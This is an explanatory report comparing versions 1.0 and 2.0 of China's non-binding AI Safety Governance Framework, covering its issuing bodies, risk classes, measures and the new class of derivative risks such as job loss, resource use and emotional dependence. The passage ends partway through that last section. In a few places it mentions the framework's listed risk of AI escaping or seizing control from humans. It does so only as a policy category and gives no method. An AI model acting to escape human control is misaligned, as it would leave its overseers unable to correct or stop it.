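# China's AI Safety Governance Framework: what changed between version 1.0 (2024) and version 2.0 (2025)

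## What the framework is and what the 2024 version said

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and recommends measures against them. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, each with an official English translation. Both versions cover risks ranging from defects in a model to the loss of human control over it. Neither version is law, but analysts outside China read them closely because the people behind the framework also shape the standards and rules that do bind Chinese companies. A risk listed in the framework may later appear in those standards and rules.

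### The issuing bodies and the framework's legal status

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, therefore lists it under standards. But Sheehan and Singer (2025) say the committee is politically under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which they consider the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, reports that the CAC guided the whole project. TC260 shared the work on version 2.0 with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre, which also answers to the CAC. Older documents call TC260 the National Information Security Standardization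 Technical Committee in English.

The CAC's first AI regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, the safety evaluations they required served mainly to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' rights. The CAC regulates online speech, but the framework it guided also covers weapons and AI that escapes human control.

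The framework is not binding. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview from a legal database, describes version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a note for the law firm Haynes Boone, also calls it non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users.

Version 1.0 of the framework is less specific than a text written for companies to comply with, such as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a draft standard for services open to the Chinese public. The draft standard requires providers to blacklist any source of training data in which illegal or "unhealthy" material exceeds 5 per cent. Users must be able to reach the switch that keeps their conversations out of training in no more than four clicks. Before applying to launch,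 a provider must assess its service against every clause and record whether it conforms to each. Version 1.0 has no comparable requirements. It contains no percentages or penalties, and it proposes registering systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity without specifying the figure.

The framework is voluntary, but guidance of this kind can become binding. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft map of the standards needed to put it into practice. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the also voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

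### The Global AI Governance Initiative

According to its opening paragraph, version 1.0 exists to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's positions on international AI policy. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. SESEC, the office of Europe's seconded standardisation expert in China, reported that Gao Lin, director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, spoke about the Initiative at a TC260 conference in early November 2023. He proposed that it should guide the writing of standards and that officials should promote it at major events. Gao presented the new framework ten months later and, according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), called it one of the government's "landmark achievements".

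Version 1.0 takes even some of its wording from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Initiative calls for "agile governance", a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, and tiered management of AI. Version 1.0 repeats all three, and a passage on supply chains repeats almost word for word the Initiative's wish to make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. The Initiative also protests against "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain; the framework lists such disruption as a risk under its own heading and mentions export restrictions by name. The Initiative had also demanded that AI always remain under human control, a year before the framework did. A phrase in version 1.0 may therefore be diplomatic language that Chinese officials had already used for some time,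 so its presence in September 2024 is not evidence of a new concern.

This origin leaves some doubt about whom the framework is for. SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes version 1.0 as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could easily adopt, though SESEC also expected new Chinese standards to follow it. Sheehan and Singer, writing about version 2.0, acknowledge that the English translation and the references to the Initiative suggest a foreign audience, but conclude that the main audience is domestic. They cite its release during China Cybersecurity Week, an event for the Chinese public, and the standards that had already grown out of the first version. Version 1.0 came out at the same annual event, and its contents also fit their conclusion. Only one of its ten governance measures concerns international cooperation, while 35 guidelines cover what companies,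 offices and individual users should do, including how to choose passwords.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The framework's title is hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". TC260's official English title uses "Safety", Mark's uses "Security", and an English announcement on the government's website, gov.cn, welcomed progress in the "security governance" of AI. In places the official translation uses "safety and security" together. The same problem arose with the *Basic Safety Requirements*. TC260 used "security" in that standard's English title, but the translators of the version for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety". They explain in a note that they use "safety" for preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" for preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage.

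Sheehan points out that *anquan* covers the extreme risks that English speakers often mean by "AI safety", the cybersecurity of models, and "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. Colville (2024) interviewed him for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* shortly after the release of version 1.0. Sheehan said that when the Communist Party spoke of *anquan* in AI, it had mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content, but that over the preceding year it had begun to use the term in ways closer to the Western concern with catastrophe. China Media Project, which ran the interview, later published a less hopeful article, *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). It argues that key parts of the official Chinese idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and cites as an example a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025.

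Version 1.0 gives some support to each side, since its list of risks includes content that threatens "ideological security" and, a few pages later, AI that seizes control from humans. How much of the document serves censorship is harder to judge. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, interprets the framework's measures on data and outputs as encouragement to screen out whatever conflicts with socialist ideology. No sentence in version 1.0 goes that far, and the phrase "ideological security" occurs once. The lawyers were probably reading the framework in light of China's binding content rules, which is reasonable when advising a client but goes beyond the text. A general commitment to *anquan* is hard to interpret without looking at the particular risk it accompanies.

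### Four principles and two classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) starts from eleven brief statements of aim. The second is to prioritise the innovative development of AI, and the prevention of risk comes directly after it. TC260 then sets out four principles:

- **Be inclusive and prudent.** The authorities encourage research and take an open attitude to new uses, but act in good time where a risk threatens national security, the public interest or individual rights.
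- **Identify risks with agile governance.** They follow the technology as it moves and adjust their measures to it.
- **Integrate technology and management.** Developers, service providers and users each carry their own share of responsibility, under government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny.
- **Promote openness and cooperation.** China shares good practice and works towards an international consensus.

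None of the four contains a condition under which a developer ought to stop.

In the rest of the document, TC260 names risks, pairs each with an engineering measure, adds policy tools for government and industry, and finishes with practical advice for people who build, provide or use AI. It sorts the risks by where they arise. DLA Piper contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has four levels of severity and attaches duties to each. Version 1.0 proposes grading AI systems in the future but does not grade its own risks.

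The framework divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including models and algorithms, data, and the surrounding systems. Application risks come from how people use or misuse AI, and TC260 groups them by where the harm occurs. The official text lists 26 lettered risks, 13 in each class, and 21 lettered technical measures.

| Class | Sub-group | Risks | An example from the text | Technical measures |
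|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Nobody can trace why a "black-box" model produced a wrong result | 2 |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | An attacker tampers with training data to make the model less reliable | 6 |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Foreign export restrictions cut off chips, software or tools | 4 |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | An official types internal information into an AI service and leaks it | 2 |
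| Application | Real world | 3 | AI teaches someone criminal techniques | 2 |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | Personalised services shut users in an "information cocoon" of what they already like | 3 |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | AI profiles groups of people, who then suffer discrimination | 2 |

The classes are not cleanly separated. The framework lists hallucination, in which a model presents invented material as fact, as an inherent risk of models and again among the real-world risks, as a danger to self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. It also lists discrimination twice, as a fault in algorithms and as a social harm. It treats the supply of chips as an inherent risk, although the threat TC260 describes comes from the policy of "certain countries" and has nothing to do with how AI works. The figure of 26 is therefore a count of headings, and comparing it with the figure for a later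 edition reflects differences in how the risks are organized as much as differences in the risks themselves.

### Technical measures, governance measures and guidelines

The technical measures are instructions to developers, service providers and users, mostly a sentence or two long. Six of them cover data, more than any other area, and several of these require compliance with existing Chinese rules on personal information, cross-border data and exports. Only two measures address the six risks from models and algorithms. Under the first, developers should make AI more explainable. Under the second, secure development standards should remove as many security flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and make models more robust, meaning less easily thrown off by unfamiliar conditions or hostile inputs. Researchers widely share these goals, but TC260 does not specify how to reach them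 or how developers would know they had succeeded.

The ten governance measures are policy tools, and most of them are work for the state and for industry bodies:

1. tiered management of AI applications, with registration of some systems
2. a way of tracing AI services, with digital certificates for public systems and labels on AI output
3. better rules on data security and personal information
4. a responsible system of research, development and use, which takes in ethical review, copyright and good datasets
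5. a more secure supply chain, with more varied sources and more open-source technology
6. research on explainability
7. shared information on threats, and plans and drills for emergencies
8. training for specialists in AI safety
9. public education, industry self-regulation and a channel for complaints
10. international cooperation, including support for an AI institution within the United Nations framework

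Some of these are concrete enough to check. For instance, TC260 asks for both explicit and implicit labels on AI output so that users can judge where a picture or text came from. Others give only a general direction, as with international cooperation, where TC260 proposes only to study an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries a stronger voice, without naming members or tasks.

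The guidelines come last and are the most practical part. There are 35, for four groups of readers.

Ten guidelines are for developers, who should, among other things, test models in sandboxes (closed environments where a failure does no harm), write detailed test reports, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Another ten are for service providers, who should publish what their products can and cannot do, promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities, and keep a contractual right to cut off customers who misuse the service.

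Version 1.0 has nine guidelines for "users in key areas", meaning government departments, critical information infrastructure, and fields that directly affect public safety or health. Under these guidelines, users should assess long-term effects before adopting AI, audit their systems regularly, and keep the AI under human authorisation and control. They should also choose strong passwords and turn on multi-factor authentication. The six guidelines for general users amount to consumer advice, such as choosing reputable products, reading the terms, keeping sensitive information out of the chat window, and watching for addiction in minors.

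### Following one risk through the table

TC260 ends the official text with a table that matches risks to measures. Each of the 26 risks has a row listing the reference numbers of its technical measures, and all 21 of these measures appear at least once. TC260 instead assigns governance measures to whole groups of risks. The six model risks share two governance measures, the four data risks share one, the three system risks share two, and the thirteen application risks share the remaining five.

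The framework calls hallucination "unreliable output." Its table lists both technical measures for models and algorithms against this risk, which are to make the system more explainable and to follow secure development standards. It also lists the two governance measures for that block of risks, which are research on explainability, including ways to correct errors in AI decisions, and a system for responsible research, development and use.

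The table has no column for the guidelines, so readers have to find the relevant ones themselves. The guidelines for developers include advice on testing before release. Under the guidelines, service providers should make sure customers understand how accurate a product is, and should be ready to explain AI decisions that significantly affect someone. Government offices should never leave a decision entirely to AI. They should record when staff reject an AI's decision, study the discrepancies, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Members of the public should set reasonable expectations of AI.

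These measures are sensible advice for using a fallible tool, but they do less to solve the engineering problem. Explainability may help a developer find out afterwards why a model invented a court case, but secure development standards address flaws and bias rather than truthfulness. The framework also includes a more relevant measure, detecting untruthful and inaccurate outputs by technical means. However, TC260 listed it under cognitive risks, and the table links it only to "cognitive warfare", the use of AI for propaganda and interference in other countries.

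Other rows list measures that seem poorly matched to the risk, so a listed measure is weak evidence that TC260 had a working answer. The table gives five measures against tampered training data, one of which is compliance with export controls and the rules on cross-border data flow. The only measure it lists against AI errors or breakdowns disrupting finance, energy or transport is tracing the end use of AI systems, whose stated purpose is to prevent the making of weapons of mass destruction. That may be a numbering error, because the emergency controls for critical sectors, which would suit this risk, appear a few lines further down among the ethical measures.

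### What the 2024 list already contained

The table is better evidence of which risks TC260 had considered by September 2024, and there were many. Version 1.0 names the risks that AI might one day seize control from humans and that it could help non-experts get nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also names security flaws that pass from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, into the products that other companies build on it.

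All three fall under subjects that Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 develops significantly, and in each case the later text builds on an existing entry. Employment also appears in the 2024 list, in a few words about changing social attitudes. Version 1.0 does not rank these risks by importance. The takeover of human affairs by machines is the last of its 26 risks, in the ethical sub-group, and has one row in the table, as does poor labelling of training data.

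## What changed in AI and in Chinese policy between September 2024 and September 2025

Version 2.0 came out a year and six days after version 1.0. Its drafters explain in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, quotes this phrase and reports two of the breakthroughs behind it: high-performance reasoning models, which greatly raised AI's intellectual abilities, and the open-source release of efficient, lightweight models, which made AI much easier to deploy. The drafters also wrote that the forms and scale of AI risk were changing quickly, along with people's understanding of them.

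The reasons in Jiang's account concern what models can do and who can run them. None of them is an accident or a known case of misuse.

### Reasoning models and cheap deployment

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, three days after TC260 published version 1.0. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. Developers train it largely on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and reward it for correct results. It needs more time and computing power for each question than an ordinary chatbot, but it does much better on tasks where an early mistake makes the later steps wrong.

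Chinese companies followed within months. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's output. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could run on an ordinary laptop. In March Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which it said performed nearly as well as R1 at about a twentieth of the size. Jiang names no company or model, but these releases match both breakthroughs mentioned in the preface.

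*Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report from July 2025, describes the same trend. It says that the best open-source models were rapidly catching up with closed ones, and that lightweight open models were reducing the cost of training and use. The report advocates open source, so it may overstate the trend. It also acknowledges that the dispute over the risks had grown fiercer in recent years, and that people disagreed even about what "open-source AI" meant. In version 1.0, TC260 had recommended open-source technology as a way to make China's supply chain more secure. By September 2025, it also had to consider how people might misuse a capable model after downloading it.

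### From framework to standards and labels

Chinese institutions had meanwhile begun to act on the first framework. In January 2025, TC260 released a draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which mapped existing standards and those that China still had to write. Sheehan and Singer report that within nine months some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in force.

The CAC and three other authorities issued the labelling rules in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September, two weeks before version 2.0 appeared. The rules require explicit labels that a person can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, and implicit labels that are stored in the file's metadata, where software can read them. TC260 had recommended both kinds in version 1.0.

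The voluntary labelling recommendation in version 1.0 became law within a year, but it was probably advance notice of a rule that was already on its way. The CAC published a draft of the labelling rules on 14 September 2024, five days after version 1.0, so officials must have been preparing the two documents at the same time.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements*, which was also drafted well before the framework existed, in 2023, became a national standard in the same period. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025 as *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), with effect from 1 November. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as shown by the prefix "GB/T" instead of "GB" in its number.

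### A safety network and an industry pledge

In February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions and has no regulatory powers. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which reverses the English name's order of safety and development.

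CnAISDA hosted a session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* ("China AI Safety Commitments Framework Released"; Wang Miao, 2025) lists four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among those present: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and David Patterson. At the session, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, joined Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others in publishing safety commitments for AI companies.

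These commitments extended a December 2024 pledge by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body whose secretariat CAICT runs. The new text added commitments to guard against risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and to cooperate internationally on safety. CAICT said it would follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. The publication of the new commitments shows that Chinese state institutes and companies were openly discussing frontier risks seven weeks before version 2.0 came out. The commitments are voluntary, however, and their publication is not evidence of how the companies behaved afterwards.

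### Leaders' statements and the AI Plus plan

China's leaders spoke about AI risk during the year, mostly in general terms. On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks that China had not faced before. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. In July, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

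Xi was more direct at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where he said that AI should "always remain under human control," according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The remark came ten months after version 2.0, so it cannot have prompted the revision.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, took the year's largest policy step by issuing its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan set a target for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), smart devices and similar products to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Sheehan and Singer link the plan to two of China's long-running problems, deflation and an ageing population, which officials hope AI will ease.

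A plan like AI Plus makes a list of application risks more useful to officials, because far more hospitals, factories and government offices will be using AI. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") describes AI Plus as a "flywheel" in which innovation and application drive each other, and argues that industry can only develop well and sustainably with safety built in. It adds that AI is harder to test than conventional software and that defences against its risks are still at an exploratory stage.

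The State Council issued the AI Plus plan only a few weeks before version 2.0, when the drafters had presumably finished most of their work, so the plan is unlikely to have caused the revision by itself. But the policy behind it was older. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) date China's stronger emphasis on AI for economic growth, and on domestic adoption, to the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January. If they are right, DeepSeek-R1 gave the government a reason to promote AI and the framework's drafters a reason to revise their list of risks.

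### Causes that observers infer

Sheehan and Singer largely agree with the preface in seeing version 2.0 as a response to reasoning models and the worldwide spread of open-source models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a news commentary with a translation of the CAC's announcement, also cites the development of large models into AI agents and progress towards brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine. Neither is among the breakthroughs that Jiang reports from the preface.

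Geopolitechs also suggests that the CAC updates the framework regularly because this lets it keep its influence, through TC260, more easily than issuing new binding laws would. The CAC did not hurry to issue such laws after its rules on generative AI. This motive would explain why a regulator that can make binding rules puts effort into a voluntary text, but it is one observer's inference, and the commentary cites no official who gave this reason.

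The framework seems to follow a yearly schedule, which may explain the timing of version 2.0. TC260 launched the first two versions during the annual Cybersecurity Week, in September 2024 and September 2025. It has since published a third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the government issued in September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The preface to version 3.0 also begins with the past year's technical progress, this time in planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and using software tools. Reasoning models and cheap open-source models may explain much of what the drafters changed in 2025, but some revision would probably have appeared that September anyway.

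### Drafting and release

The CAC again guided the drafting, but CNCERT/CC, the emergency response centre, took the lead for version 2.0. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) and the announcement that Geopolitechs translated both report this. TC260 had led version 1.0, and its preface to version 3.0 again names TC260 as the organiser. CNCERT/CC usually handles cyberattacks and network failures, so its leadership might suggest a more operational approach. But the change may mean little, since both bodies answer to the CAC and the announcement still describes version 2.0 as a TC260 technical document.

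CNCERT/CC brought in specialist AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer found many of China's leading experts on AI policy, evaluation and standards among the contributors. The acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities, Alibaba, Huawei and influential technical organisations close to the government. Alibaba is a major developer of open-source models, so its participation gave the drafters access to practical knowledge but also gave a company with a commercial interest in such models a part in describing their risks. The acknowledgements do not show how much influence any contributor had.

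Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) announced the release on 8 September. The organisers of Cybersecurity Week released version 2.0 at the event's main forum on 15 September. The week ran until 21 September, with its main events in Kunming, Yunnan province. It also had twelve smaller forums, on subjects that included AI safety, the security of government systems and the protection of personal data.

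According to the CAC's announcement, the drafters considered the latest developments in AI, tracked how the risks were changing, refined the risk categories, explored ways to grade risk, and updated the measures for prevention and governance. An unnamed CNCERT/CC official added that the new version would help cooperation on AI safety across borders and industries. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the new version a "significant upgrade" and presents it as an attempt to balance innovation with governance.

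Version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, including one on being able to return a model to an earlier version. Some commentators nevertheless describe a more dramatic change between the versions. Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual", citing more than 30 practical measures in version 2.0, including that same ability. It also says version 1.0 had three classes of risk, but it had two.

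SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is closer to the CAC's own description. According to SESEC, the drafters kept the first version's overall structure and added detail throughout. SESEC considers the most important changes to be the grading of risks and the finer classification, which includes a third class of risk for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. It also notes that the drafters reorganised the safety guidelines around the stages of an AI system's life.

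## The new class of derivative risks: work, resources and social ethics

Version 2.0 adds a third class of AI risk, derivative risks, to the two in version 1.0. This class covers AI's wider effects on society, the economy, the environment and ethics, including falling demand for labour, the electricity and water that data centres consume, and emotional attachment to chatbots. Together, accounts of version 2.0 describe eight derivative risks. Five had no entry of their own in the 2024 list, and the other three come from the group that version 1.0 called ethical risks.

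### From two classes to three

Commentators disagree about whether version 1.0 already had a derivative class. SESEC counts two classes in version 1.0 and treats the derivative class as a later addition. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to version 1.0 and gives job displacement, the power consumption of data centres and students' loss of creativity as examples of derivative risks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024) supports SESEC. Under its principle of agile governance, TC260 identifies risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application", and the risk chapter has two matching headings. None of the 26 entries mentions lost jobs, electricity or creativity. Geopolitechs' other example, AI that escapes human control, is in the 2024 list, but as an application risk. Geopolitechs covers both versions in one article and probably attributed the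 newer list to the older version by mistake.

Chinese commentary also dates the third class to 2025. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the three versions in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!"). He said that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks and version 2.0 added derivative risks, including those to employment and ethics.

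| Class | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 13 risks: models and algorithms (6), data (4), AI systems (3) | Class kept, with more detail |
| Application | 13 risks: cyberspace (5), real world (3), cognitive (2), ethical (3) | Class kept; the subjects of the three ethical risks now appear among the derivative risks |
| Derivative | No such class | At least 8 risks: effects on society and the environment, and ethical concerns |
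| Total | 26 | "Nearly thirty", according to Sheehan and Singer |

The drafters probably combined some of the older risks when they added the eight derivative ones. Version 1.0 had 23 risks outside its ethical group, so keeping those unchanged and adding eight would have given version 2.0 at least 31. Sheehan and Singer report "nearly thirty", though they may have counted differently. Hallucination and discrimination were obvious candidates for merging, since version 1.0 listed each of them twice.

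The change in the categories matters more than the change in the total. In 2024, TC260 attributed AI risks either to technical flaws or to people who misuse the technology, sometimes with malicious intent. This leaves out harm from AI that works as intended and is used lawfully. For example, bookkeepers lose their jobs when a company replaces them with software, even if the software is reliable and the company has no criminal purpose. Version 1.0 did include a risk of this sort, the disruption of the social order, but listed it among the application risks, where it fitted poorly. Version 2.0 has a separate class for such effects.

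In a commentary that Jiang reports, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, credits the new class with bringing social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival within the scope of AI safety governance. Scientific activity seems to be new. But the 2024 list already had short entries on the social order and on AI seizing control from humans, so version 2.0 expanded those two subjects rather than introducing them.

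Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") says that the drafters of version 3.0 updated the classification of risks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) confirms that they kept all three classes, including the new class of derivative risks. The English translation of TC260's version 3.0 calls this class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, but the Chinese word is the same in both.

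### What is new and what moved

The next table compares each derivative risk with the closest passage in version 1.0. "Moved" means version 1.0 listed the same subject among its ethical risks.

| Derivative risk in version 2.0 | Closest passage in version 1.0 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Falling demand for labour | A phrase about changing "views on employment" | Expanded into its own entry |
| Use of electricity, land and water | None | New |
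| Discrimination | An ethical risk: AI profiles groups, who then suffer discrimination | Moved |
| Disruption of the social order | An ethical risk, in almost the same words | Moved |
| Weaker independent learning and creativity | A phrase about changing views on education | New |
| Research ethics in biology and genetics | None | New |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | No risk, but a guideline on addiction in minors | New as a risk |
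| Loss of human control over AI | The last of the ethical risks | Moved and expanded |

Each of the three ethical risks in version 1.0 thus has a successor in the derivative class. Jiang is right that the category first appeared in 2025, but three of its eight risks are not new concerns.

### Demand for labour

Version 1.0 mentioned employment once in its list of risks, in the entry on the social order, where TC260 warned that AI could transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The warning was about attitudes to work and did not address whether there would be enough jobs.

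Version 2.0 addresses the amount of work available. In Jiang's translation, AI is changing the forces and relations of production, Marxist terms for a society's means of making things and the way it organises ownership and work around them. Capital, technology and data become more important to the economy while labour loses value, and the outcome is "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". The passage Jiang quotes gives no figure or date and does not name the occupations most at risk.

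Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0's entry about jobs a clear advance on the brief and ambiguous reference of 2024. They compare it with the old sentence on the social order, which could suggest that one replaced the other. Jiang's quotations show that the drafters kept the old sentence, which is about attitudes, and added a separate entry about jobs.

Economists are less certain that demand for labour will fall. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports the views of two of them in *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* ("China Steps Up Early Warning of AI Job Replacement"). Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit said that a productive new technology replaces workers but also allows production to expand, and the net effect depends on how much new demand it creates. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, for example, but also created demand for long-distance travel, and nobody yet knows what the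 equivalent will be for AI. Xu also said that if every company uses AI to cut costs, total demand may shrink, because the wages one company saves are income that another company's customers would have spent.

Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore said that workers lose their jobs quickly in a technological revolution, while the industries that might employ them take longer to appear. He thought it was hard to predict what those industries would be, so for now governments could do more by slowing the replacement of workers. By his account, the decline in demand could do a great deal of damage even if it was temporary.

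China's AI Plus plan had already called for assessments of the risk that AI applications pose to employment before version 2.0 of the framework was released. It also called for officials to steer innovation towards fields likely to create jobs.

More measures followed in late 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao. On 23 October the State Council published a draft opinion on "employment-friendly" development, which proposes creating new AI occupations and opening up AI jobs in emerging fields. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the authorities would strengthen monitoring and early warning of job replacement. Wang also said they would adapt social security to changes in how people work and add occupations such as model trainer and data annotator to the national classification.

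These policies would help the government notice and cushion job losses, but as the newspaper describes them, none would stop an employer from replacing staff with AI. Xu thought official guidance on layoffs might come later, and expected officials to promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

### Electricity, land and water

Version 1.0 did not cover the environmental effects of AI. Two of its entries dealt with the risk that China might not have enough working computers. One described how attackers might use up computing resources or spread a security threat from one part of the computing infrastructure to another, and the other covered foreign restrictions on the supply of chips.

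In version 2.0 the drafters added the opposite concern, that computing uses too many resources. Jiang reports their warning that the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" is speeding up consumption of electricity, land and water, and making it harder to balance supply with demand and to meet goals for green, low-carbon development. The drafters called the construction disorderly, which puts the blame on poor planning, and did not suggest in this passage that China should build less computing capacity or use less AI.

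China's energy policy takes a similar approach. China Daily reports that the National Energy Administration has an action plan to give computing infrastructure a safe and reliable energy supply while moving it towards low-carbon sources. The plan also promotes the use of AI in the energy industry.

Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that Chinese provinces find it hard to trade green power with each other because wind and solar output varies and long-distance transmission is expensive. The government has responded with policies that support sending renewable electricity directly to data centres, and with industrial parks that have their own renewable sources and storage.

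Water is a more local problem. Data centres often need a lot of it for cooling, and the west and north of China are already dry. According to Carbon Brief, the governments of Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu now require data centres to use water more efficiently. These requirements are more specific than anything in the passage on resources that Jiang quotes, and local governments can enforce them against individual data centres.

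### Discrimination and the social order

Version 1.0 had two entries on discrimination. The one listed under ethical risks concerned using AI to collect information about people's behaviour, status and personality, sort them into groups and treat those groups differently. This could happen even if the model worked properly. TC260 added that AI could widen the "intelligence divide" between regions that benefit from AI and those that do not.

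SESEC lists the amplification of bias among the ethical concerns in version 2.0's derivative class. It fits better there than among the application risks, where version 1.0 placed it, because the 2024 entry already described "systematical and structural" discrimination, which affects a whole society. SESEC's summary does not suggest that the drafters changed their view of the problem when they moved it.

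The entry on the social order changed even less. According to both versions, AI alters the tools and relations of production, restructures traditional industries and changes how people think about employment, having children and education. For the change in these views, the official English text of 2024 uses "transforming" and Jiang's translation of the 2025 text uses "upending", but that difference may come from the translators.

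Neither version of this sentence explains how AI would change attitudes to having children, or why that change would be harmful. A government worried about a low birth rate might fear that AI companions will replace families, while an official concerned with public order might fear that a generation will see no point in studying for jobs that AI can do. The wording is broad enough to cover both fears, so it gives regulators little guidance on what to prevent.

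### Learning, creativity and research ethics

Sheehan and Singer quote a warning in version 2.0 that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". This concern differs from the old phrase about views on education, because a student who still values education may learn less if a chatbot writes their essays. SESEC describes the risk as a threat to education and innovation, which extends it from individual students to the country's supply of new ideas.

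The 2024 text came closest to addressing dependence on AI tools in its entry on "information cocoons", which narrow what a person sees. Dependence is a different problem because it weakens a person's ability to do things without help. A more varied feed might counter an information cocoon, but it would not teach skills such as writing.

The entry on research ethics is also new. In Sheehan and Singer's summary, AI makes biological information more widely accessible and so creates new ethical risks in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. The same information could help someone make a biological weapon, but version 2.0 lists that risk separately, under misuse. Research ethics concerns scientists with legitimate aims who may still do work that an ethics committee would have refused. The two problems can call for different measures, because institutions can require their scientists to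 seek approval but have no such control over terrorists.

### Emotional dependence on human-like AI

The last new entry concerns products that imitate a person, such as a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Version 2.0 warns, in Jiang's translation, that such products can lead users "to form emotional dependence", which then affects their behavior. Version 1.0 advised general users to watch for addiction in minors, but it did not mention addiction in adults or list addiction or dependence among the risks.

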